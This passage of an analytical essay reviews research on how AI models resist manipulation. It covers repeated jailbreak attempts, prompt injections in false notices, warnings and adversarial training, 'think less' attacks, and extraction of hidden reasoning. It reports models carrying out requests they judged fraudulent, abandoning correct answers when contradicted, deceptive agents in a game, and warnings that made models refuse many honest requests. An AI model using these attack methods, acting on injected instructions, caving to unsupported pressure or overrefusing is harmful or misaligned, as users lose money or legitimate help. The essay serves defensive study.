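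The company that runs the model, however, can keep a record of past attempts. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make an attacker easier to detect. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success, and each failure has a 1 percent chance of getting the attacker's account permanently closed. He then has about a 17 percent chance of succeeding before he loses the account, whereas with unlimited attempts he would eventually succeed. The 1 percent figure is invented, and an attacker who can open another account can keep trying.

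A record can protect the model only if the attacker cannot change it. Developers often supply the conversation history themselves, and the model cannot check whether it is complete. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes a feature that prevents developers from editing the model's earlier context. Anthropic says the feature is meant to make the model harder to copy, and it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. It could also make the history within a session more trustworthy, but it does not carry that history into the next session.

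### A person reset after every call

In a thought experiment, the widow's memory, mood and surroundings return after every call to what they were at nine o'clock on Tuesday morning, but the caller keeps his notes. On the first call, he says he is from her bank, she asks which branch, and she hangs up when he hesitates. On the second, he names the branch before she can ask, so she asks why the bank hasn't written to her. By the thirtieth, he has an answer to everything she is likely to say and knows that her voice softens when he mentions her grandson, while to her he sounds like a calm, well-informed man calling for the first time.

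She still has whatever protected her at nine o'clock. If she had read the leaflet by then, she remembers it as well on the thirtieth call as on the first. She also keeps her general knowledge of banks and liars. But she lacks the evidence that only the series of calls could give her. She doesn't know that this is the thirtieth call, that the same man claimed to be a tax official an hour ago, or that he answers so easily because he learned her questions on earlier calls.

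A sensible person would look foolish in this situation. If she had a 99% chance of resisting each call, she would more likely than not have lost her savings by the 69th, and sooner if the caller improved. That wouldn't mean her judgment was worse than that of a neighbor who had received two such calls in his life and refused both. For the same reason, a model's failures over thousands of attempts don't show that its judgment is worse than that of an ordinary person who has faced only a few.

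Erasing a person's memory after every scam call can only multiply a weakness she already has. If no story would make her hand over her savings by phone, each call has zero chance of success, and a million calls make no difference. This matters for the dispute over whether jailbreaks reveal shallow values or missing memory. Suppose a decent chemist, whose memory was erased after every conversation, would refuse a thousand times to give a stranger the recipe for a nerve agent, while a model gave in on the 300th attempt. Missing memory would explain why the attacker got 300 equally good chances, but not why one of them worked on the model when none worked on the chemist.

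The chemist might well give in. An interrogator who could rehearse on him a thousand times might find a story that worked, such as one about a chemical leak at a warehouse and a rescue team that needed to know what had escaped. Ordinary experience can't settle this, because nobody has ever faced a manipulator with that advantage. Police interrogators come closest, and some innocent people confess to them, but a suspect remembers the earlier questioning.

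Thacker imagines a harsher situation in which aliens keep a man alone in a room and will kill him if he displeases them. They forbid him to say anything offensive, then order him to say "I hate you!" He doesn't know what the aliens are trying to achieve, so he can only guess which instruction matters more. He lacks both memory of earlier attempts and an understanding of his situation. Current models are closer to the widow, since their weights contain a great deal about fraud and why people forbid things. They may still resemble the man when a developer has told them little about their job.

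A model differs from the widow in two ways that favor the attacker. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so repeating the same message can produce a different answer, whereas the widow would presumably give the same answer if she were in the same state each time. In the drug-synthesis experiment, Meincke and colleagues sent each prompt 500 times and often got a mixture of refusals and compliance. An attacker can also approach many copies of a model at once, while the widow can take only one call at a time.

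The person whose memory is reset is the right comparison for a model facing a user who opens one new chat after another, or an attacker who keeps sending injections to the same assistant. The relevant figure is the chance of at least one success within k attempts on that particular case, where k is the largest number of attempts the user or attacker can make. This comparison also suits the question of what persistent memory could add, because the widow's two cases differ only in whether she has her memory.

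### One story for thousands of people

Many swindlers send the same email to thousands of people and wait for the few who reply. Each recipient gets the email once, so she has no earlier attempt to remember, however good her memory is. If each of 1,000 people has a 0.2 percent chance of believing the story, the swindler can expect two victims and has about a 14 percent chance of finding none.

Anthropic's system cards point out that a prompt injection in a popular web page or a mass email works in much the same way. Each assistant that reads it may be encountering it for the first time, and the attacker doesn't need to know whose assistant it is. One would estimate the harm by multiplying the success rate of a single attempt by the number of assistants, without accounting for anything they learned from earlier attacks.

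The spread of outcomes is different, though. People differ, so a story that fails with one may succeed with another. A thousand assistants that run on the same model have the same weights, so in the extreme case a message works on all of them or on none. With the same average of 0.2 percent, there would then be a 99.8 percent chance of no victims and a 0.2 percent chance of a thousand. The actual result should lie between these extremes, because the assistants' tasks and instructions differ and their replies are partly random.

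An attacker can improve on these odds by trying messages on his own copy of the assistant, which forgets each attempt, and sending only one that works to thousands of others. To cover this case, a tester needs to measure both the chance of finding a working message within k attempts and the share of other assistants on which that message also works.

If each assistant sees a malicious email only once, a shared memory might protect them where separate memories would not, much as employees' reports could protect their colleagues in the ETH Zurich trial. A developer who learns of an injection from one user can also protect the others.

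## Warning a model and training it on attacks

A developer who learns that an email has tricked one user's assistant can protect the others in two ways. She can add a warning to the instructions that the assistants receive at the start of every session, which takes a few minutes. Or she can collect similar attacks, pair each with the response the model should have given, and train the model further on the pairs, which is called adversarial training. The software has to put the warning in the context window again each session, whereas training changes the weights, which apply in every later session.

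Each method resembles part of human inoculation. A warning alone is like forewarning, and a warning with a weakened example of an attack and its refutation is like a full inoculation message, such as the bank's leaflet. Adversarial training is more like the exercises on the back of the leaflet, where the widow practices on sample phone calls.

A warning is meant to make people feel threatened enough to prepare. There is no evidence that a model feels threatened, and it can't prepare between messages because it computes nothing then. This difference may not matter much, since in the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, people's memory of the lesson predicted their resistance better than their motivation did.

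Models don't forget a defense the way people do. The climate text lost about half its effect on people in eight days, but software can insert the same warning in every session, and a model's weights don't fade either. Within a session, though, the manipulator's text also stays in the context window. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) cites research by Fastowski and Kasneci in which repeating the same false information could make models less uncertain and move them away from what they had known.

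The attacker also faces the same preparation every time. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026) reports success rates of up to 96 percent on a set of 50 items when the attacker remembered earlier attempts and the target did not. A person who hears about a new scam from a neighbor is better prepared from then on, but a model's weights stay the same until the next training run, so any gap in its training remains for every user until then. If warnings work, they could close the gap sooner.

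### A warning against false notices

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They used 196 false notices, nearly all from fictional organizations, and paired each with an honest notice from the same organization. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords, codes or payments, much as familiar scams do. The other 117 gave false information about schedules, places or procedures.

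Five models acted as assistants. Each model first rated how credible a notice was on a seven-point scale, and giving this rating in itself reduced harmful actions. The user then asked the model to do what the notice called for, using simulated tools that could submit a web form, send a payment, message people or add a calendar event. The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the model called the tool with essentially complete details, including those that would cause the loss.

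The warning was 44 words long. It described messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees as a common means of fraud, and it instructed the model: "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting." Two longer messages combined a warning with a misleading example and a refutation. The example read like a news report in one and like the false notices in the other. A text of similar length on an unrelated subject served as a control, in case any extra text changed the models' behavior.

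The table shows how often the models carried out the requests. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Harmful, no message | Harmful, unrelated text | Harmful, warning | Harmful, refuted example (report, notice) | Honest, no message | Honest, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 74% | 53% | 62%, 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 87% | 79% | 81%, 82% | 99% | 97% |
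| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 99%, 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 73% | 52% | 56%, 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 29% | 7% | 16%, 11% | 89% | 48% |

The warning reduced harmful actions by about 8 to 21 percentage points in four of the five models, compared with the unrelated text. In the fifth, Qwen3-14B, the two-point drop was not significant. Neither set of refuted examples did better than the plain warning in any model, and in Llama both did significantly worse.

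Poor examples could explain part of this. The report-style example came from a pool of machine-written "misinformation". Two annotators checked 150 items from that pool and found none that was verifiably false. But the notice-style example had the same form as the attacks, and it also did no better than the warning.

In an earlier, smaller test by the same team, using 20 notices the researchers wrote themselves, a worked example did help Gemma-2-27B. The model took harmful actions in 74 percent of trials after an unrelated text, 44 percent after the warning and 23 percent after the warning with the example, and it still completed about 90 percent of honest requests. The example added almost nothing for Gemma-2-9B, and Llama did better with the warning alone. A refuted example may therefore help some models, but these results don't show how to predict which ones.

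### What the warning cost

Gemini 3.6 Flash seems to have benefited most from the warning, since its harmful actions fell from 29 to 7 percent. But the share of honest requests it completed also fell, from 89 to 48 percent. If 10 in 1,000 requests rested on a false notice, the warning would prevent about two harmful actions and leave about 400 more honest requests undone.

If every request that Gemini did not carry out counts as a refusal, the warning lowered its discrimination (d′) from 1.8 to 1.4 and its response bias (c) from 0.3 to −0.8. On these figures, the warning made the model much more likely to refuse but no better at choosing what to refuse. In Llama and the two Gemma models, d′ also fell by between 0.3 and 0.4, though the Gemma figures depend on very few refused honest requests.

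The test may be partly responsible. The warning told the models to check with an official source, but they had no tool for doing so. A model that took the warning seriously could only decline or ask the user to check. The widow's leaflet is more useful because she can call the number on her card. Giving an assistant a trustworthy way to check a notice might preserve much of the protection with fewer drawbacks, but Kanaan and colleagues leave that to future work.

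The warning also worked better against the tricks it mentioned, which included account verification and fees. In Gemma-2-27B, it reduced harmful actions from 34 to 6 percent for notices that asked for credentials or payments, but only from 98 to 82 percent for notices that gave false schedules and procedures. The other open-weight models showed the same tendency. Gemini refused every request for credentials or payments even without a warning, so all of its improvement came from the other notices. The wording of the warning may not fully explain the difference, because the two groups of notices also differ in topic and in the kind of loss, and a model often cannot verify whether an office has really changed its opening hours.

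### Distrusting a notice and acting on it anyway

With the warning or either refuted example, the models' credibility ratings better separated false notices from honest ones. Even Qwen3-14B's ratings improved, though it still acted on nearly all the false notices. Without any warning, the models carried out 27 to 99 percent of the harmful requests whose notices they had just rated 3 or lower out of 7.

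Two further experiments suggest that much of this comes from the user's request. In the first, the user only forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the assistant to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54 percent of their earlier level, and honest ones fell by a similar proportion. In the second, the researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam to the notices. The models' ratings dropped by almost one point on average, but harmful actions dropped by only 4.8 percentage points.

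A defense that only makes a model more suspicious may therefore fail to prevent most of the harm. Several other studies of warnings measure what a model says about a text, so their results may not show how much harm the warnings prevent.

In *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026) had models consider why someone might have written a text before deciding whether it was disinformation. The model first looked for five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views, and explained its answer for each. It then read the text again, along with its own analysis and a warning that the text might hide malicious intent, and made its decision. Across five models and five English datasets, the average F1 score rose from 0.716 to 0.778. F1 combines the share of disinformation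 that a model catches with the share of flagged texts that really are disinformation, so a model can't raise it much by flagging everything.

The improvement was larger for articles than for social media posts, and it also appeared in texts published after the models' training data ended. The main comparison tested the warning and the analysis together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The five aims are mostly political, and none covers the case of the man who wants the widow's savings.

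*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that models were less easily persuaded when prompted to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. This resistance is a good sign only if the models still accept sound arguments.

A model that looks for rhetoric may also miss lies that use none. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, gave 20 models false medical claims. The models were especially likely to accept a false recommendation written in confident clinical prose, like that of a hospital discharge note. Most kinds of fallacious argument made the models less likely to accept the same claims.

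### Training on false notices

Kanaan and colleagues also trained two of their models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on 498 short conversations. In half of them, the user asked the model to act on a false notice, and the correct response was to do nothing and advise the user, in a fixed sentence, to verify the message. In the other half, the notice was genuine and the correct response was to do what the user asked. As a control, they gave other versions of the models the same amount of training on genuine notices only. They trained each version three times, with different random starts.

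They then tested the models on 204 real attacks, adapted from fact-checking archives and fraudulent text messages, and on 203 honest requests, none of which had appeared in the training. The table gives averages over the three runs, except for the untrained models, which they tested once.

| Model and test | Harmful, untrained | Harmful, control | Harmful, trained on both | Honest, untrained | Honest, trained on both |
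|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rates the message first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma, rates the message first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.0% |

Training on both kinds of notice reduced harmful actions in every test, and the only large downside appeared when Gemma rated the message first. Unlike the warning, the training seems to have improved discrimination. By the same calculation as before, d′ rose from 0.4–1.2 in the untrained models to 1.9–2.5 in the trained ones.

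Training on genuine notices alone made both models more likely to carry out attacks. A company that trains a model to do its routine office work could therefore weaken the model's resistance even if the training data contains nothing malicious, and should test the model again afterward.

Llama's results varied widely across the three runs when it did not rate the message first. Its rate of harmful actions was on average 27 percentage points lower than in the control, but the 95 percent interval ranges from a reduction of 62 points to an increase of 8. A developer releases only one set of weights, so she needs to test that specific set.

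A high d′ may also be due as much to the choice of notices as to the models' ability to tell true from false. In the one training pair that the paper prints in full, the false notice says that a university is closing immediately and that students will lose their financial aid unless they reapply by five o'clock. The true one says that registration for a volunteer fair is open. A model could learn to tell these apart by treating urgent messages as false, and it would then reject a true notice about a real deadline. The human trials had the same problem, because their false headlines were lurid and their true ones were dull.

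Combining training with a refuted example reduced harmful actions further, to 12.9 percent in Llama and 7.4 percent in Gemma. But the models then completed only about three quarters of honest requests, and Kanaan and colleagues advise against the combination. They acknowledge that the models used the same tools in training and testing, and that no attacker adapted to the defense. All the models except Gemini are fairly small, and the newest commercial models resist hidden instructions far better in their developers' own tests.

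### Protection only against known tactics

A model can learn to reject the attacks in its training examples without learning what makes them attacks. For example, some models refuse a request but comply when the user translates it into Zulu or rephrases it in the past tense. To detect this, testers have to keep some kinds of attack out of training and then test the model on them.

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) trained four models on fact-checked false claims, each with a label and a correction. They call this form of adversarial training "model immunization". They mixed 1,611 such claims with about 30,000 ordinary questions and answers, so the claims made up about 5 percent of the training material. After training, the models rejected 76 percent of new false claims on average, up from 46 percent, and their scores on a test of general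 knowledge hardly changed.

When the training covered only health claims, the model rejected 84 percent of new health claims, 69 percent of science claims and 62 percent of political claims. Untrained models rejected about 46 percent of false claims overall, so some of the protection probably carried over to other topics. Refutation can also protect people against new arguments. It did not do so in one of McGuire's experiments, but it gave some protection in other experiments at the time.

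Raising the share of falsehoods in one model's training material from 5 to 20 percent increased its rejection rate from 79 to 85 percent but lowered its score on the general knowledge test by 2.7 points. The rejection rate counts only false claims, so a model that called everything false would score 100 percent. Raza and colleagues mention this risk but leave it to later research, along with the question of how often a model would need a "booster". A booster would have to teach the model about new falsehoods, since the old lessons don't fade.

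*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) found more encouraging evidence that training can make models more robust to unfamiliar tactics. The researchers sorted persuasive appeals into three families, based on credibility, emotion and logic. They trained a small set of added weights on two families and tested the model on the third, which they had also not used to choose the final version. The models still became more robust. But in this test, as in Raza's, the researchers decided beforehand which attacks to hold back, while a persistent manipulator looks for whatever the training missed.

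HealthExec also quotes a 2026 commentary by van der Linden and Kyrychenko, two psychologists at Cambridge, who want to immunize medical models during training. They suggest fine-tuning a model on false health claims while instructing it to produce misinformation. They expect the model to give more truthful answers or push back on false claims when someone later asks it to be helpful. HealthExec reports no test of this idea.

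*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding to the training examples an instruction to show an unwanted trait, so that the model shows the trait less once the instruction is removed. The method is therefore not inoculation in the psychological sense.

### Resisting bad persuasion and accepting correction

Training can also make a model refuse or dispute almost everything. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) showed this with older models and proposed a remedy that later researchers have developed further.

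Their training material came from two small models that discussed trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, such as one that gave way and one that held firm, and the discussion branched from each of them. The researchers scored a reply y by the right answers it contained or led to:

s(y) = correct(y) + the sum of s over all direct replies to y,

where correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who merely says "I disagree" earns nothing for the remark itself, but earns a high score if the right answer comes out later. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies. One version learned only from cases where it was right to resist, another only from cases where it was right to give way, and a third from equal numbers of both.

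Half of the discussions in the main test were attempts to talk the model out of a right answer, and the other half were attempts to talk it out of a wrong one. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B ended up with the right answer.

| Training | Started with the right answer | Started with a wrong answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
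| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training this large model only to resist nearly eliminated its ability to accept a correction. The training didn't help protect the model's right answers, though it did in two smaller models. Results varied widely between runs, and in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions.

Another test shows that training a model only to resist can look successful even when it makes the model's initial answers much less accurate. The researchers asked a trivia question, then told the model that they doubted its answer and asked whether it was sure. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 73.1 to 40.1 percent. The model trained only to resist lost 0.4 points, but its accuracy was only 43.9 percent before the researchers objected. The model trained on both kinds of case went from 73.2 to 73.4 percent. Gudjonsson's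 Shift score for people has a similar weakness.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) also trained models on both misleading and corrective persuasion in a successor study, *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, which added questions about safety. When a persuader argued for the wrong answer to these questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 4.2 percent correctly before the training and 76.5 percent after it. The researchers report that the model also became more receptive to corrections, which did not happen when they trained it only to resist persuasion.

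Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at what makes a model with balanced training change its answer. In the 8B version, the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted nearly all of its decisions. How confident the other party sounded made no significant difference. This is a good defense against bluster, but it depends on the model knowing something about the subject. If a notice falsely says that an office has moved its deadline to noon today, the model may find that deadline just as plausible as the real one.

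## Reasoning before answering in models

A model may not be able to tell from its training that a notice moving an office's deadline to noon is false. Someone who gets a call from a plausible stranger has the same problem, and can hang up, think, and call their bank. A model's closest equivalent to hanging up is reasoning before answering, which means writing out intermediate thinking before it replies or acts.

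Reasoning before answering can help because a model generates text in sequence, and each new piece can draw on everything already in the context window, including the model's own reasoning. If an email tells the model to forward the user's other messages to a stranger, the model can compare that instruction with its task, which was only to write a summary. It can also recall a rule that text inside an email is material to read rather than an order to follow, or name the tactic, such as the sender posing as the user's employer.

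A deadline in a message doesn't hurry a model the way it hurries a person, because the model's settings and training determine how long it reasons. The model can use that reasoning to compare a request with its task, but this only exposes requests that don't fit. If the user wants a summary of sales and the email contains a false sales figure, the comparison won't reveal it. The model would have to check the figure against another source, as the widow does when she calls her bank.

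Some evidence suggests that naming the tactic helps. Modzelewski and colleagues found that models detected disinformation better after they had considered why someone might have written it. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) proposes a similar defense against misleading evidence, an early warning based on the deceptive intent behind it. The warning reduced the shifts in the models' beliefs and made them evaluate evidence more cautiously, though more caution is an improvement only if the models still accept honest evidence.

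### Training a model to reason about its rules

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to tell the parts of its context apart, such as the user's instructions and the text of a web page. There must be rules for what to do, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply them to cases unlike those in its training. The researchers claim only that more reasoning helps the model apply the rules.

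*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced a method meant to teach a model its rules and how to apply them. Ordinary safety training leaves a model to infer the rules from examples of good responses. With this method, developers first give a model the written rules together with a request and have it reason about how the rules apply. They keep the examples that follow the rules well, delete the rules from the prompts, and train the model on those examples. The model learns to recall the rules in its reasoning when they are not in its context window. In a second stage, another model that can see the rules scores new answers, and further training reinforces the answers that score well.

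If this works, it should help with the weakness that the essay on jailbreaks called shallow values. A rule against helping people make nerve agents applies equally in Zulu and English, so a model that recalls the rule depends less on having seen a similar request before. The method can't help where the rules are vague.

Zaremba and colleagues give an example of a model reasoning about its instructions under attack. The model was told to multiply two numbers and ignore a marked block of text, which an attacker had filled with 22 multiplication problems that all had the answer 42. The model first wrote that its answer should comply with OpenAI's policies. It then described the pattern and raised 42 as a possible answer, but rejected this as wrong because the pattern came from the block it had been told to ignore.

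### When more reasoning stops attacks

Zaremba and colleagues tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with different amounts of reasoning. They did not train the models on the attacks or tell them what to expect. In the arithmetic tests, the attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but for an attack of a given length, the success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned more.

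The results were similar when the models had to answer a question from a web page containing hidden instructions to reply with the word "COMPROMISED". More reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most versions of this test. It also made the models more resistant to 35 known jailbreaks.

Another test came closer to repeated manipulation. An automated attacker had up to 25 attempts and saw the model's response to each one, while the model kept no record of earlier attempts. More reasoning still protected the model when the attacker wanted a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, but it made little difference when the attacker wanted information for a harmful purpose. In those cases, the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts.

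The attacker often succeeded by removing the harmful purpose from the request. In one case, it turned a question with an obviously dangerous aim into a general one about online privacy tools. Zaremba and colleagues argue that answering the new question may not break any rule, so they attribute the result to their scoring rather than to a weakness in the models. This is a fair defense of the individual answers, but a user who gets the information he wanted has still succeeded. Longer reasoning about an ambiguous rule won't necessarily prevent that.

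Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning the model was doing. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | Prompts from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
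| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences among the middle levels could easily be due to chance. Prompts from other levels also worked about half as often at the highest level, which matters when an attacker tests a message on one assistant and then sends it to many others.

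### Attacks on the reasoning itself

The tax official's noon deadline works by leaving the widow no time to think. Zaremba and colleagues describe a similar attack on models, called "think less", in which a prompt gets the model to shorten its reasoning. Adding this prompt to 64 examples of the wrong answer the attacker wanted was considerably more effective against o1-mini than using the examples alone, but it had much less effect on o1-preview. Operators can watch for "think less" attacks because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

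Unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases where the models reasoned longest than in typical cases. The researchers suggest that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause such loops deliberately. Attacks that were harder to resist may also have caused both the longer reasoning and the higher failure rate. Reasoning that helps on average can still fail in a particular session, and an attacker who can open new sessions needs only one such failure.

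### Smaller models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the main comparison with 12 openly available models of 7 to 32 billion weights. They set the length of the reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, the software cut it off and asked for the final answer. If the model stopped early, the software added "Wait" to keep it going.

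With more reasoning, one of the models, QwQ-32B, ignored about 75 percent of injected instructions, up from 35 percent. When users tried to extract a secret password, it withheld the password in about 80 percent of cases, up from 60 percent. But more reasoning made little difference to how often the models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 percent of them no matter how long it reasoned.

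Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are often ambiguous. Another likely reason is that the prompts in the injection test included an explicit rule against following instructions in the data, while for harmful requests the models had to rely on whatever rules they had learned in training. This fits the view of Zaremba and colleagues that reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has.

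The results changed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning as well as the final answer. Some products show users the reasoning, and it may contain a password or dangerous instructions that the model then leaves out of its reply. If each token has at least a chance p of revealing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L.

This is the formula for success within k attempts, with tokens in place of attempts. If p is 0.01 percent, for example, the chance is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The models' measured results also got worse with length. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the injected task fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent.

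That figure exaggerates the danger of prompt injection. A model that works through an injected instruction and then rejects it has done what the user wanted, even if the instruction appears in its reasoning. Exposed reasoning is a more serious problem when the attacker wants information, because he can read it in the reasoning itself. In those tests, the longest reasoning lowered the share of safe cases by about 60 percent for passwords in R1-Qwen-14B, and by 20 to 40 percent for harmful requests across the models.

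Hiding the reasoning from users solves only part of the problem. In a public competition cited by Wu and colleagues, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also do harm before it reaches a final answer. When the researchers simulated this, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe tool calls in 100 percent of cases with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in only about 87 percent with 8,000 tokens. The models wrote out the calls without having real tools, so the test shows that the risk exists but not how large it is in commercial products.

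### Reasoning settings in commercial models

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced. The best way to find out what reasoning adds in a current model is to run the same attacks on it with reasoning on and off. Anthropic has tested its models both ways, but the comparisons in its older system cards may be misleading because of the error, since corrected, in the runs without reasoning.

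A commercial model may also vary how much it reasons. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an "adaptive" mode in which the model adjusts its reasoning to suit the task, and developers can choose among four effort levels. At the default level, the model reasons before answering most requests, but at lower levels it does so more selectively. Testers should therefore use the same settings as the finished product. Otherwise, a model that reasons at length during testing might resist an injection disguised as a routine message, but follow it in a product set to lower effort, where it answers such messages quickly.

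### Resisting another model's arguments

*Reasoning or Rambling?* tested whether reasoning also helps models resist persuasion. Target models first answered multiple-choice questions, and another model then argued for a wrong option. The results cover only questions that the target had first answered correctly. In models with switchable reasoning, turning it on reduced how often targets adopted the wrong option by an average of 3.4 percentage points. When the persuader sent its own reasoning along with its argument, the reduction was 10.4 points. Telling models without built-in reasoning to "think step by step" helped less.

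Reasoning helped the targets resist, but the persuader was also more convincing when its reasoning was visible, often for reasons unrelated to the quality of that reasoning. In one set of tests, the persuader succeeded 46.3 percent of the time with its argument alone and 65.8 percent when it added its reasoning. Replacing that reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length still gave 62.3 percent, and replacing it with repetitions of the conclusion gave 70.9 percent. A manipulator might therefore gain more by making a message longer than by making it more logical. Content did matter somewhat, since using another model's reasoning about the same question lowered the success rate to 32.4 percent, perhaps because it contradicted the persuader's argument.

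### Giving way to contradiction

A manipulator doesn't always need an argument. *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user told a model that its correct answer was wrong and asked it to check. This is much like the second half of Gudjonsson's test, in which the examiner tells people they have made errors. The questions were about images, such as charts, geometric figures and university exam material. The table shows each model's average accuracy on three collections of questions and, in the last column, the share of its correct answers that it abandoned.

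| Model | Correct before | Correct after | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 73.2% | 47.6% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | 41.1% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3% | 40.5% | 42% |

The models often invented reasons for their new answers. In one example, all three correctly gave the radius of a circle as 5, then changed it to 4 and explained the change with flawed reasoning. People can also reason toward an answer they already favor, and here the user's objection seems to have steered the models' reasoning.

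Zhu and colleagues also assembled 1,025 questions on which accuracy fell by more than 53 points. They chose these questions because the same three models tended to give way on them, so the larger drop is weak evidence of how often models give way in general.

These results compare answers before and after the contradiction, not the same model with and without reasoning, so they don't show that reasoning makes models easier to fool, despite the title. The untrained model tested by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues lost 33 points when a user expressed doubt, but it was answering trivia questions, so the two drops aren't comparable. Some of the models' new answers may also have been ordinary mistakes on a second try at a hard question.

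The results show that a model can reason its way to the right answer and then abandon it when a user disagrees without offering evidence. But the user in this test contradicted only correct answers, so the results don't show whether a model that kept its right answers would also have kept wrong ones.

### Judging correctly and acting anyway

A model can also judge a message correctly and then carry out the request in it. In their tests of false notices, Kanaan and colleagues asked models for a credibility rating, which was a very short form of deliberation because it produced only a number. In one further condition they left out the rating, and in another they reminded the models of their rating. The table shows how often the models carried out the harmful request.

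| Model | No rating | Rating first | Rating and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 11% |

Leaving out the rating raised harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average (95 percent interval 13 to 18). The rise was 27 points for notices that asked for credentials or payments and 7 points for notices about schedules, places and procedures. A test that asks a model to assess each message first may therefore make the model look safer than it will be in use, where nobody asks for an assessment.

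The models often carried out requests even after giving them low credibility ratings. Gemini rated the notices about schedules, places and procedures at only 1.7 out of 7 on average, yet carried out 48 percent of those requests. Reminding the models of their ratings reduced harmful actions by another 16 points on average, though it had no effect on Qwen3-14B. The average reduction suggests that the ratings had not fully affected the models' actions before the reminder.

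This gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Kanaan and colleagues did not distinguish between a model that acted without comment and one that acted but warned the user. A doubtful calendar appointment does little harm if the model warns the user, but a payment may be impossible to recover. Testers should still look at what a model does, since sound reasoning doesn't protect anyone if the payment goes through.

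Acting on every doubt would not be safe either. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents play a game in which each must choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses points. Only one agent knows which room is which, and it may warn the others, mislead them or say nothing. Across 237 cases in which an agent received an honest warning, agents that questioned the warning entered the death room twice as often as those that didn't.

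The experiment doesn't show that voicing doubt caused the bad choices, since distrust could have caused both. Agents had reason to be distrustful in this game, because the informed agents, drawn from eight recent models, behaved deceptively in 73 percent of all runs, counting silence as deception. But these particular warnings were true, and the agents that doubted them did worse.

### The same starting point every time

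*Reasoning or Rambling?* gives a definition of an agent that makes it clear why reasoning can't replace a memory of earlier sessions. An agent is a partly random function

o = f(q, c),

where q is the current message, c is the record of earlier messages and replies in the conversation, and o is the output. A stateless model starts every session with the same c, which is empty except for any instructions from the developer. If an attacker sends the same q in a hundred new sessions, the possible replies and their probabilities are the same each time. Reasoning is part of how the model gets from q and c to o. It can make better use of what they contain, but it can't recover a refusal from last Tuesday that appears in neither.

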